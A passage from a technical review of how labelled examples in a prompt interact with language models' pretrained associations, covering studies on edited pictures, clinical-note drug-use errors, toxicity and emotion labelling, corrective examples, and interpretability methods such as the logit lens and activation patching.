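| No examples | 32.1% |
| Animals, with the number of legs | 54.4% |
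| Plain shapes, with their number | 43.5% |
| Animals, with their colour | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs, with their shape | 25.2% |
| Blank pictures in place of the animals | 28.4% |

The blank pictures are the most informative control. They kept the prompt's length and format the same, but accuracy fell below the zero-shot level, so the improvement must have depended on what the example pictures contained.

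Plain shapes produced about half of the full gain, even though they include no animals and so do not contradict any belief about legs. Correcting a belief about a cue normally takes examples that contain the cue (see the section on probability theory). The shapes helped without it, presumably because they made the model more likely to count what was shown and less likely to rely on the kind of animal.

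In another control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels of 32 examples in simple tasks that had no misleading cue. The accuracy of the 235-billion-weight model fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while that of the 2-billion-weight model stayed at about 63%. The large model was using the link between pictures and labels, which the small one largely ignored.

Examples were much less useful when the model could not count reliably. On pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere, examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others, such as 10 and 15. They also helped less with edited animals that had four or five legs. Some of the remaining errors on edited animals may therefore be counting mistakes.

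Vo and colleagues found earlier that examples did little to correct such errors. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples and too narrow a range of answers.

### Finding the source of an error

A model may make an error because it has a wrong association, because it can't detect the right cue, or because the test itself is confusing. Experiments that contradict what the model knows can suggest a different cause than experiments that hide that knowledge.

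Comparing a model's scores with real and shuffled column names doesn't show whether the real names help. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Correctness* with TabLLM, a language model that classifies table rows written out as text. On a credit dataset, TabLLM did as well with neutral names as with the real ones, so the real names provided no benefit. Shuffling the names still lowered its score by 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the shuffled names did harm. On a bank dataset, TabLLM scored 0.089 higher with the real names than with neutral ones, but a further 0.032 higher with shuffled names. Similarly, a poor score with reversed labels doesn't show how much the ordinary labels were helping.

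Ambiguous examples show which cue a model uses, but not why. When text-davinci-002 ignored punctuation, the test could not distinguish a strong bias toward sentiment from a failure to detect how the reviews ended. Disguising the whole task removes correct and incorrect associations together, so the result shows only whether they helped on balance. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy when the lipophilicity task was disguised, but several of its associations about lipophilicity could still have been wrong.

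Experiments with edited pictures locate the source of an error most precisely, because they change one property at a time and use a separate test with plain shapes to measure the model's ability to count. But this works only if the right answer is visible in the input. A mushroom's record doesn't include whether it is edible, so the model has to learn that from labels or already know it.

For the mushroom task, a better test would disguise a single cue. Researchers could replace "almond" with a neutral code such as "smell A" in every record and leave "foul", "fishy" and the other smells unchanged. If the model then classified these mushrooms more accurately with the same examples, its association with the word "almond" must have been causing errors. If accuracy stayed the same, the errors would more likely come from a shortage of examples with that smell.

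## Real annotation tasks where the model's associations are wrong

In ordinary annotation tasks, the model's associations match the dataset's labels on most inputs but not all, so the labelled examples have to change a few of the model's answers without affecting the rest. The causes of errors are also harder to find, because researchers did not plant the wrong association and can only infer it from the inputs the model gets wrong.

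### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the social history section of hospital notes. The models first had to copy out any words about drugs, then decide whether the drug use was current, past or absent. The study's main measure is the false positive rate, which is the share of notes with no recorded drug use for which the model reported some.

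Llama-3.1-70B made far more of these errors when the note recorded that the patient drank or smoked. Sakib and colleagues tried adding three or eight examples to the prompt, warning the model never to infer one behaviour from another, and combining examples with step-by-step reasoning. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on notes from the same collection. The table gives false positive rates for notes with and without recorded use of each substance, and the gap between the two rates in percentage points.

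| Model and prompt | Alcohol | No alcohol | Gap | Smoking | No smoking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 | 61.1% | 29.8% | 31.4 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 | 36.4% | 18.0% | 18.4 |
| 70B, eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 | 30.2% | 20.0% | 10.2 |
| 70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 | 29.6% | 11.2% | 18.4 |
| 70B, step-by-step | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 | 25.9% | 10.7% | 15.2 |
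| 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 | 74.1% | 33.7% | 40.4 |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 | 36.4% | 7.3% | 29.1 |

Three examples barely changed the gap in error rates between drinkers' notes and other notes. Errors in drinkers' notes fell from 66.2% to 48.3%, but errors in the other notes fell by almost as many points. The examples made the model less likely to report drug use in general, while a record of drinking still added about 37 points to the error rate. The corresponding gap for smoking shrank from 31.4 points to 18.4 with three examples, and to 10.2 with eight.

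Many patients both drank and smoked, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The published percentages imply that there were 367 notes without drug use. Of these, 59 recorded only drinking, 76 only smoking, 86 both and 146 neither. On the 59 drinking-only notes, Llama-70B made 33 errors with no examples, 26 with three and 32 with eight. On the 76 smoking-only notes, it made 36 errors with no examples and 15 with either three or eight. The examples therefore corrected much of the model's association between smoking and drug use, but little or none of its association between drinking and drug use. Perhaps the examples included a smoker who took no drugs but no drinker who took none, though this is a guess.

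The warning addressed exactly this kind of inference, but the alcohol gap was still 35.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning was the most effective prompt, and it still left a gap of 27.0 points.

A model that never predicted drug use would have a false positive rate of zero. Sakib and colleagues do not report how many real drug users each model missed, so some of the improvement may have come from missing more of them.

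The association varied widely between two other large models. Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, had an alcohol gap of 50.7 points with three examples, wider than the general model's. Qwen-72B made many errors throughout, with an alcohol gap of 15.9 points and no smoking gap.

The patient's sex may be another misleading cue. In notes on patients who drank, Llama-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Giving the model three examples barely reduced the difference, from 17.5 percentage points to 16.3. The comparison includes only about 41 women, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

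### What caused the clinical errors

Sakib and colleagues tested whether the words themselves caused the errors by deleting them. Deleting mentions of alcohol from drinkers' notes lowered Llama-70B's zero-shot error rate on those notes from 66.2% to 55.2%. Deleting mentions of smoking from smokers' notes lowered the rate on those from 61.1% to 56.8%. The words had some effect, but it was much smaller than the gaps in the table.

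One reason could be that the study never deleted both kinds of mention together, so a drinker's note often still recorded that the patient smoked. But 59 notes recorded drinking alone, and after the deletion the model still made errors on 24 of them (41%), compared with 23 of the 146 notes that recorded neither habit (16%). Something else in the drinkers' notes must also have contributed.

The cause could be the way clinicians write about drugs when a patient drinks, or it could be the deletion itself. The paper's sample note reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol." If the researchers removed only "alcohol," the remaining "Patient occasionally uses" would sound more like drug use than the full sentence did.

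The models may also have applied a broader definition of "drug" than the annotators did. Alcohol and nicotine are drugs in the medical sense, and a model that copied out "alcohol" as a drug mention would then report current use. That error would come from the meaning of the label rather than from an association between drinking and drug use, and a definition in the prompt could fix it. Counting the words that the models copied out in the first step would help to distinguish these two explanations.

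Sakib and colleagues write that the biases probably come from pretraining. They infer this from the zero-shot errors and did not examine any training text or compare models before and after instruction tuning. In the general population, people who smoke or drink heavily are more likely to use other drugs, so a model could have learned this correct statistic and applied it to a question about what one note records.

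This also limits what we can expect fine-tuning to do. If drug use is more common among the smokers in the training notes, training on them rewards the model for using smoking as a cue. Fine-tuning cut the 8B model's false positives from 189 to 74 of the 367 notes, but the fine-tuned model still made errors on 41% of the notes that recorded both habits, compared with 2% of those that recorded neither. By this report's definition, the labels did not overwrite the association. The larger Llama-70B made 64 errors with the step-by-step prompt and no fine-tuning.

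### Corrected and spoiled answers in toxicity labelling

Casanova and colleagues studied toxicity classification, where the likely problem is the model's definition of the label. Nine models labelled 1,000 messages from each of five datasets, first zero-shot and then with the dataset's own definition, four random examples balanced between the two labels, or both. Other prompts used automatically selected examples or a definition from a different dataset.

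Despite the 34.8% rescue rate, average accuracy hardly rose. It was 80.3% zero-shot, 82.0% with the dataset's definition, 81.5% with four examples and 81.6% with both.

The difference arises because the dataset's definition also spoiled correct answers. It changed 11.3% of all answers. With only two labels, each change either corrects an error or creates one, so a net gain of 1.7 points means the definition corrected about 6.5 answers in every 100 messages and spoiled about 4.8. A model whose errors are often corrected can also have many correct answers spoiled. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest overall rescue rate, 44.2%, but a hate-speech definition borrowed from a Twitter dataset spoiled 21.0% of its correct answers, more than for any other model.

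The 34.8% figure pools good prompts with deliberately bad ones. The study's totals are consistent with eight prompts per error, five of which contained a definition from another dataset. The pooling makes little difference here, because the dataset's own definition corrected about 33% of errors by the calculation above.

The results for examples are weaker evidence about the limits of in-context learning, because the prompts included only four. The models were already right on about 80% of messages, so most random examples matched the answer they would have given anyway. If each example has a 20% chance of contradicting the model, the chance that none of the four does is about 41%, though balancing the labels would change this somewhat. A prompt with no contradicting example contains little evidence that the model's boundary between toxic and harmless messages should move.

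Casanova and colleagues also tested irony and subjectivity. Zero-shot accuracy on these tasks was only 65.1%, so random examples were more likely to contradict the model. Four examples raised average accuracy to 78.8% and corrected 45.0% of the errors. By these figures, the examples made only about 3% of the previously correct answers wrong.

Changing the definition can evidently also make the models classify much more or much less text as toxic. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with a broad definition of toxicity in games to 78.4% with the Twitter definition of hate speech.

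The paper also reports that a borrowed definition can work better than the correct one, since the Fox News definition averaged 82.6% and the datasets' own definitions averaged 82.0%. This comparison is unfair because the 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label. Leaving out that dataset would also raise the models' zero-shot accuracy by about two points.

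Another measure in the study bears more directly on whether examples remove the prior's influence. The researchers asked each model to describe the target concept in its own words and measured how similar the description was to the dataset's definition. Within a given dataset, models with a closer description tended to be more accurate zero-shot, with a correlation of 0.41. If four examples had overwritten the models' own concepts, this correlation should have fallen towards zero, but with the examples it was 0.62. Both estimates are too uncertain to show that the correlation rose, but there is no sign that it disappeared.

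### Confident errors and disputed labels

The models also output a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of errors scored 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those scored above 90. This fits the idea that stronger priors are harder to override, although these scores are only a rough guide to the probability a model gives a label.

Average confidence was 87.0% zero-shot and between 85.0% and 90.6% with each definition, whether borrowed or correct. A user who filtered out uncertain answers would therefore not notice that the prompt contained the wrong policy.

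A less worrying explanation for some of the stubborn errors is that the label was wrong or at least open to dispute. Suppose a model disagrees with 20 labels in 100, and five of those labels are mistaken. A prompt that corrects seven of the 15 real errors has a true rescue rate of 47%, but the measured rate is 35% because all 20 disagreements are counted as errors. The distortion would be greatest among confident answers, where the model is most likely to be right.

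To test whether biased labels explained the result, Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset whose creators had tried to reduce bias in labels for comments about identity groups. Rescue rates were still only 24.9% to 38.2%. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the test does not show how many of the remaining disagreements concern borderline messages on which reasonable annotators would differ.

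### Emotion labels and the effect of size

Annotators disagree even more often about emotions. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) asked models to mark all the emotions, if any, that each tweet or Reddit comment expressed. They tested two base models with 7 billion weights, the chat versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, and GPT-3.5.

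To estimate the prior, the researchers mostly used prompts whose examples had random labels, which show the format of the task but not which posts express which emotion. They then gave the models correctly labelled examples and measured how similar the resulting predictions were to the true labels and to the random-label predictions. They call the difference between these two similarities the pull of the prior.

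One of their similarity measures, the Jaccard score, divides the number of emotions that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If one answer is "joy, surprise" and the other is "joy", the score is 0.5. The appendix of *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* gives the scores for Llama-2-70B on Reddit comments with 15 examples:

| Predictions from correctly labelled examples, compared with | Jaccard score |
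|---|---|
| The true labels | 0.291 |
| Predictions from randomly labelled examples | 0.558 |
| Predictions from other correctly labelled examples | 0.554 |

In the last two rows, replacing the correct labels with random ones changed the predictions no more than choosing different correctly labelled examples did. Predictions made with random labels scored 0.255 against the true labels, only 0.036 lower than predictions made with correct labels.

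More examples did not help much. With 25, the score against the true labels was 0.314, compared with 0.305 for random labels. Choosing the 25 examples most similar to each post raised the score to 0.378. This supports the earlier advice to select examples that contain the relevant cue, but the predictions were still at least as similar to the random-label predictions as to the true labels.

The true labels were at least partly predictable. A much smaller classifier, trained conventionally on the labelled posts, scored over 50% higher than the language models on Reddit comments. The models could also reproduce a set of emotion labels from examples when the labels matched their existing associations. When the researchers replaced the true labels with the predictions GPT-3.5 had made after seeing randomly labelled examples, its score, now measured against the replacement labels, almost doubled.

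The prior influenced Llama-2-70B more than Llama-2-13B, and it also influenced GPT-3.5 very strongly. Only smaller models ever made predictions closer to the true labels than to their prior. This seems to contradict the reversed-label experiments, in which larger models within some families were better at overriding their priors.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the conflict. A model can follow reversed sentiment labels by learning one rule, which every example supports, and a larger model may identify that rule sooner. Emotion labels follow no single rule, so the model has to learn where a particular group of annotators drew the line for each of seven or more emotions, and one comment marked "anger" contains little information about that. Under Bayes' rule, a learner that already has a good general idea of anger should change it only slightly in response to such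 weak evidence, and a larger model presumably starts with a better idea.

The comparison between models also doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The two smallest models were only pretrained, while the larger ones were also trained for chat, which often seems to strengthen priors. The two Llama-2 models avoid this problem because both are chat versions, but they provide only one comparison.

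Some of the apparent flexibility of small models may be noise. Chochlakis and colleagues found that larger models' random-label predictions varied less from run to run. A small model with erratic predictions will have a low similarity to its own prior even if it learns nothing from the labels.

### Majority votes and step-by-step reasoning

The same group then tested whether disputed labels explain the strong pull. Most datasets combine several annotators' answers by majority vote, and the result can be inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. If one annotator marks sarcasm as anger and another marks it as joy, a sarcastic comment's label depends on who else labelled it, and a model could reasonably give the examples less weight.

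*Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on emotion recognition and the detection of moral themes such as loyalty and authority. The models received up to 45 examples, labelled either by one annotator or by majority vote. The posts and their order were the same in both cases.

If inconsistent votes cause the problem, models should predict a single annotator's labels better than the majority vote, and they usually did. When the researchers ranked the sets of labels by how well the models predicted them, the majority vote came at the 22nd percentile on average. Correct examples in the prompt also improved predictions of the majority vote less than predictions of the average annotator's labels. Models often did better with annotators who disagreed with the majority.

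This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 11 annotators and most of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that majority voting explains only part of the gap between language models and conventionally trained classifiers. The conventional classifier learned from the same majority votes, so the labels must contain patterns that the language models did not learn from examples.

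Reasoning did not solve the problem either. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), experts wrote an explanation for each example, and the models wrote their own before answering. Only the smallest model improved substantially at classifying emotions. The larger models' answers were closer to those from prompts with random explanations and labels than to the correct labels.

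The researchers nevertheless judged 95% of GPT-4o mini's explanations about emotions reasonable, and 89% even when the examples in the prompt were random. The model could evidently write a plausible justification for whatever answer its prior favoured.

In the clinical notes, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning cut Llama-70B's false positives well below the level with examples alone. The most likely reason is that a note either records drug use or does not, so a model that works through the text can notice when the evidence is missing. Rereading a comment doesn't show where a group of annotators drew the line between sadness and anger. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and today's reasoning models may make better use of the examples.

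### Showing a model its own mistakes

If ordinary examples are too weak, pointing out where the model goes wrong might help. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested this on 17 text-classification datasets with four models of 6 to 8 billion weights. The prompt contained eight examples, each with a text, the model's predicted label and the correct label. It ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to supply the correct label.

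The researchers varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 scores on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. The dataset is balanced, so macro-F1 is close to accuracy. The ordinary prompts contained the same texts and correct labels but no predictions.

| Share of examples the model had got wrong | Ordinary examples | Corrective examples |
|---|---|---|
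| 0% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 86.0 | 12.9 |

Across all datasets and models, corrective prompts did significantly worse once a quarter or more of the examples were corrections. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the corrections confused the models. The last row suggests, more specifically, that Llama learned that the correct label is always the opposite of its first prediction. Reversing every first prediction would turn a score of 86.0 into about 14, very close to the 12.9 that Llama scored.

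This was a reasonable conclusion from eight examples in which the first prediction was always wrong, but it was useless for classification because it concerned the predictions rather than the reviews. The model also learned it surprisingly readily, given that a Llama model of the same size followed eight reversed film-review labels only slightly more than half the time. Reversing a word already in the prompt seems much easier than reversing an association stored in the weights.

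The extreme conditions are also unrealistic. A model that gets 92% of film reviews right would seldom get more than one of eight random examples wrong, and with so few errors the corrective prompt did almost no harm but brought no consistent benefit. On harder datasets, where the model might realistically get a quarter or half of the examples wrong, some scores rose by a few points and others fell.

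With the ordinary prompts, examples the model had misclassified were no more useful than those it had classified correctly, although they should contain more information about where its associations are wrong. This may be because misclassified texts are more likely than average to be atypical or mislabelled, so a prompt made up entirely of them could be a poor guide to the rest of the dataset.

Casanova and colleagues found a different problem when models could see their earlier answers. With no pattern of corrections to copy, the models mostly repeated those answers. Over three turns, the researchers gave six models examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider, each time showing the model its previous answers and confidence. This corrected only 18.7% of a sample of toxicity errors, and 8.5% of those made with high confidence.

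In the mushroom study, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 99.7% with 60 stored cases. GPT-4o could not learn a rule such as "change the answer", because the stored cases no longer contained its wrong answers and it was given no first guess to revise for each new mushroom. Its written notes directed its attention to features like smell.

GPT-4o was also far more capable and had more examples. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense got similar results in preliminary runs with a 70-billion-weight Llama and with more examples, so the format of the corrections is probably the more important difference. They did not test written explanations of the errors, so we can't tell from their results how much GPT-4o's notes helped.

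## What happens inside the model when examples and prior disagree

The evidence so far for a prior's influence comes from models' answers, which cannot show how the examples changed those answers. When a model given examples with reversed labels marks an enthusiastic review NEG, the examples may have replaced the usual association for that prompt, or the association may still favour POS but have less effect than the examples. If the association is still active, it could determine the answer for another review where it is stronger or the examples are less relevant.

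### Tools for looking inside a model

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-J has 28). Each layer adds to the lists in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs (small networks that work on one token at a time) process the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

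The logit lens performs this conversion early. To get GPT-J's prediction after 16 layers, a researcher takes the list at the final token, skips the other 12 layers and converts the list into scores. If POS scores higher than NEG, the prediction at layer 16 leans towards POS. A poor result doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a middle layer may hold it in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

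Researchers switch off, or ablate, an attention head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many prompts, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If accuracy changes, the head was probably contributing to the answer. However, the replacement values can also change accuracy by disrupting later layers that don't normally receive such values, so researchers compare the result with the effect of switching off random heads.

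Activation patching copies a model's internal values from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with correct labels and saves the output of one layer, such as layer 7. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt with false labels and replaces layer 7's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from wrong to correct, layer 7 carries information that made the two runs differ.

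### Correct answers in the middle layers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens on 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion weights. The 14 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples, labelled either correctly or falsely. In the falsely labelled prompts, every example of a class had the same wrong label. In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label shown in the examples about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so it was following the new mapping and not just guessing.

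Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples had correct or false labels, but in later layers it rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the gap in accuracy reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With false labels, predictions after layer 16 were more accurate than the final answers on all but one dataset. The other ten models, including three instruction-tuned ones, showed the same pattern.

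To find out which parts of the later layers were responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off either all the late attention heads or all the late MLPs. The table gives average accuracy against the true labels.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late heads off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
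| GPT-J (6 billion) | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Switching off GPT-J's late heads restored about 10 points, compared with less than one for its late MLPs. Halawi and colleagues used an artificial task to find five heads that drew information mainly from the labels of examples in the query's own class. Switching off these five closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false labels, averaged over the 14 datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

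These results trace only part of the examples' influence to the late heads. Switching off those heads in GPT-J reduced the gap from 28 points to 17, so the false labels had already affected the first 16 layers. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model, switching off the late heads did not help.

Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film-review task. With false labels, the middle layers had done better than chance when the original words were used, but they no longer did with the letters. Their above-chance accuracy must have depended on what the label words mean, which is part of the prior.

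The study treats the demonstrated labels as errors that the model should resist. In the mushroom task, however, the labels were right and the prior was wrong, so heads like these would help, and switching them off would tend to bring back the wrong answers.

### Copying labels and learning a mapping

Liu studied a more extreme case, in which all eight examples had the same label. In the main task, the model read a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and had to answer "dog" or "cat". When all the examples were labelled "cat", each of the six models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced examples.

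Meaningless labels had just as strong an effect. When every example had the label "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

Liu's conclusion that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers seems too strong. In a test with four possible labels (dog, cat, bird and fish), when no example had the label "dog", Pythia-1B almost never gave that answer, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave it for 44% and 46% of the dogs. Liu also argues that the nonsense result contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because no sensible task fits such labels. But a Bayesian learner that has seen eight nonsense labels could reasonably expect the ninth label to be nonsense too.

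The logit lens showed a late reversal in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. After eight "cat" examples, layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" for nearly all the dogs, but by layer 14 this had fallen to none. Liu takes this to mean that the model works out the right answer and then discards it. But the test included only dogs, so a layer that favoured "dog" for every animal would also have scored 100%. With balanced examples, accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the last layers, which suggests that the high middle-layer scores partly reflect a general preference for "dog".

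Patching gives stronger evidence about the layers involved. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced, correct labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced run's 0.443. Across all possible sets of three layers, patching restored only 18% of the difference on average. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took five layers to restore 89%.

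Switching off the heads that pushed most strongly towards "cat" did not restore "dog" as the answer, and it made the model less accurate with balanced examples. Other heads could apparently supply the same label, so the influence of the examples did not depend on a few heads.

Copying a label can look like learning a new mapping. In one test, seven of the eight examples were mislabelled. Placing the one correct example last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing it first had no effect. Liu recommends ending prompts with a correct example, but all the test animals were dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also have scored 100%.

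The same problem could affect reversed labels. If the prompt and the test both contained only enthusiastic reviews, and the prompt labelled them NEG, a model that always answered NEG would appear to have learned the reversal perfectly. Including both classes in the examples and the test prevents this, because a constant answer then scores only 50%.

A stricter control is to change the sentence in one example and keep every label the same. A model that only copies labels and ignores the inputs should give the same answer. Gao and Gao tried this with invented label words and six examples. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87, which reduces the odds of the correct label by a factor of about 18. A replacement from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the model was using the pairing between sentences and labels.

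Gao and Gao traced how this works by patching the models. Heads in the middle layers add the class of each example sentence to the vector at the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels whose class matches. The model is still copying, but it chooses which label to copy by comparing inputs, which is enough to follow a new mapping.

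### Common answers that displace correct ones

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on tasks with exact answers and no contradicting examples. The model had to count identical letters, decode words whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet, or form an acronym from a list of words. The prior here is a preference for common answers. When counting, for instance, the model was usually right if the answer was a multiple of ten and almost always wrong otherwise.

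In one case, the model correctly decoded a word letter by letter as i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield", a more common word.

Zhang and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge. The other was light fine-tuning on 2,000 to 8,000 problems with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. None of the correct answers in the test appeared in the training problems.

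| Condition | Counting | Shifted letters | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

After fine-tuning, counting accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead declined as the sequences grew longer. Fine-tuning helped less with multiplication and with writing a given number of letters, where no answer is especially common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already encodes what it needs to solve the first three tasks, but that the prior steers it towards other answers.

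The instruction is good evidence for this in the counting and acronym tasks, because it contains no information about how to solve them. Fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because thousands of solved problems could also teach the model a better procedure. For example, the model could learn the simple rule of joining the first letters of words, which would also improve its accuracy on new acronyms.

Zhang and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers that predict the answer from a layer's numbers, but the probes' accuracy fell to about 0% on answers that were not in their training set. Two existing methods for reducing the prior's influence inside the model scored only 3.9% and 6.7% on acronyms. The prior and the correct answer may not be separate enough inside the model for one simple adjustment to remove the prior.

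### Whether examples outvote the prior or erase it

Gao and Gao measured the influence of the examples and of word meaning separately. They wrote each prompt twice, once with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with these two labels swapped. With the usual labels, word meaning supports the demonstrated answer, and with swapped labels it opposes that answer. This gives two equations:

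margin with usual labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows word meaning. The table shows the averages for four Qwen3 base models, each given 12 examples.

| Weights | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Margin, usual labels | Margin, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
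| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | 1.05 |

P was larger in the larger models, whereas it would be zero if the examples had erased the prior. The larger models followed swapped labels better only because R grew faster than P. A margin of 1.05 makes the demonstrated label about three times as probable as the other, while a margin of 6.74 makes it more than 800 times as probable. The examples therefore overrode the 8-billion-weight model's prior on average but were far from erasing it.

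Gao and Gao's ablations suggest that R and P come from different parts of the model, which the equations alone don't show. Removing most of the MLPs lowered the margin by 3.8 with meaningful labels but by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones.

Some heads suppress the prior, so "outvoting" is a slightly incomplete description. Switching any of these heads off increases P. Their combined effect rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, so larger models suppressed word meaning more strongly as well as giving the examples more weight. Instruction tuning the 4-billion-weight model raised R to 7.30 and P to 6.75. It strengthened the influence of the examples and the prior by similar factors, which may be one reason instruction tuning doesn't always make reversed labels harder to follow.

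In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) disputes the idea that the pretrained answer competes with the answer the examples support. In tests on nine models with up to 13 billion weights, 72.7% of the classified failures came from the model attending too much to recent examples, and none came from the pretrained answer overriding the other at the output. However, Kim calls a prior "high" once the correct answer has a zero-shot probability of 1%, whereas a prior about film reviews can exceed 90%. The result is therefore weak evidence about strong priors.

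Evidence is mixed on whether the examples and the prior compete in the model's late layers. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models with one false example among several correct ones, in tasks where pretraining gave them no useful answer. Probes detected both the true and the false rule in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed clear predictions only in the last layers. Since no prior was involved, a late change in the prediction may reflect how these models form any answer, rather than a conflict with the prior.

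Context can also change a model's processing much earlier. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones using the internal representations of Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than any that Halawi and colleagues tested. After the model had read that it was "opposite day" and seen two reversed answers, the classifier's results reversed.

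Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their classifier had learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained another on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both. This is possible only if the model retains information about the truth while its answers are reversed, which supports the view that context does not erase the prior.

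But in longer role-play conversations, even the second classifier's results reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The reversal was visible from about a third of the way through the layers, while results for general science questions stayed roughly the same. We therefore can't safely assume that the early layers always keep the original answer, although a few labelled examples are very different from a long role-play and may not act as early.

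### Evidence from larger and newer models

Most of the detailed measurements come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Halawi and colleagues studied models released in 2023 or earlier. The best evidence from larger models concerns pictures. Wang and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to find which parts of a picture the models represented as, for example, "peacock" or "leg". With 16 examples, the models paid less attention to the parts that suggested the usual answer and more to those that showed the correct one.

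To test whether the misleading parts caused errors, Wang and colleagues hid them from the model while it answered without examples. Accuracy at counting legs rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B. Hiding the same number of random parts helped less. In this task, examples seem to change which evidence the model uses as well as how it weighs the final answers. The shift in attention also appeared in Qwen3-VL 4B, but its counting improved much less than the 32B model's, so the shift does not guarantee a large improvement.

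Some priors may also be weaker in larger models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rely on the general frequency of words. This reliance was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the model's width (the number of values used to represent each token), so doubling the width would reduce it to about a quarter. It was also lower in 12 of 13 models with further training. The result covers only a preference for common words, so a specific association, such as one between almonds and poison, could remain as strong as before.

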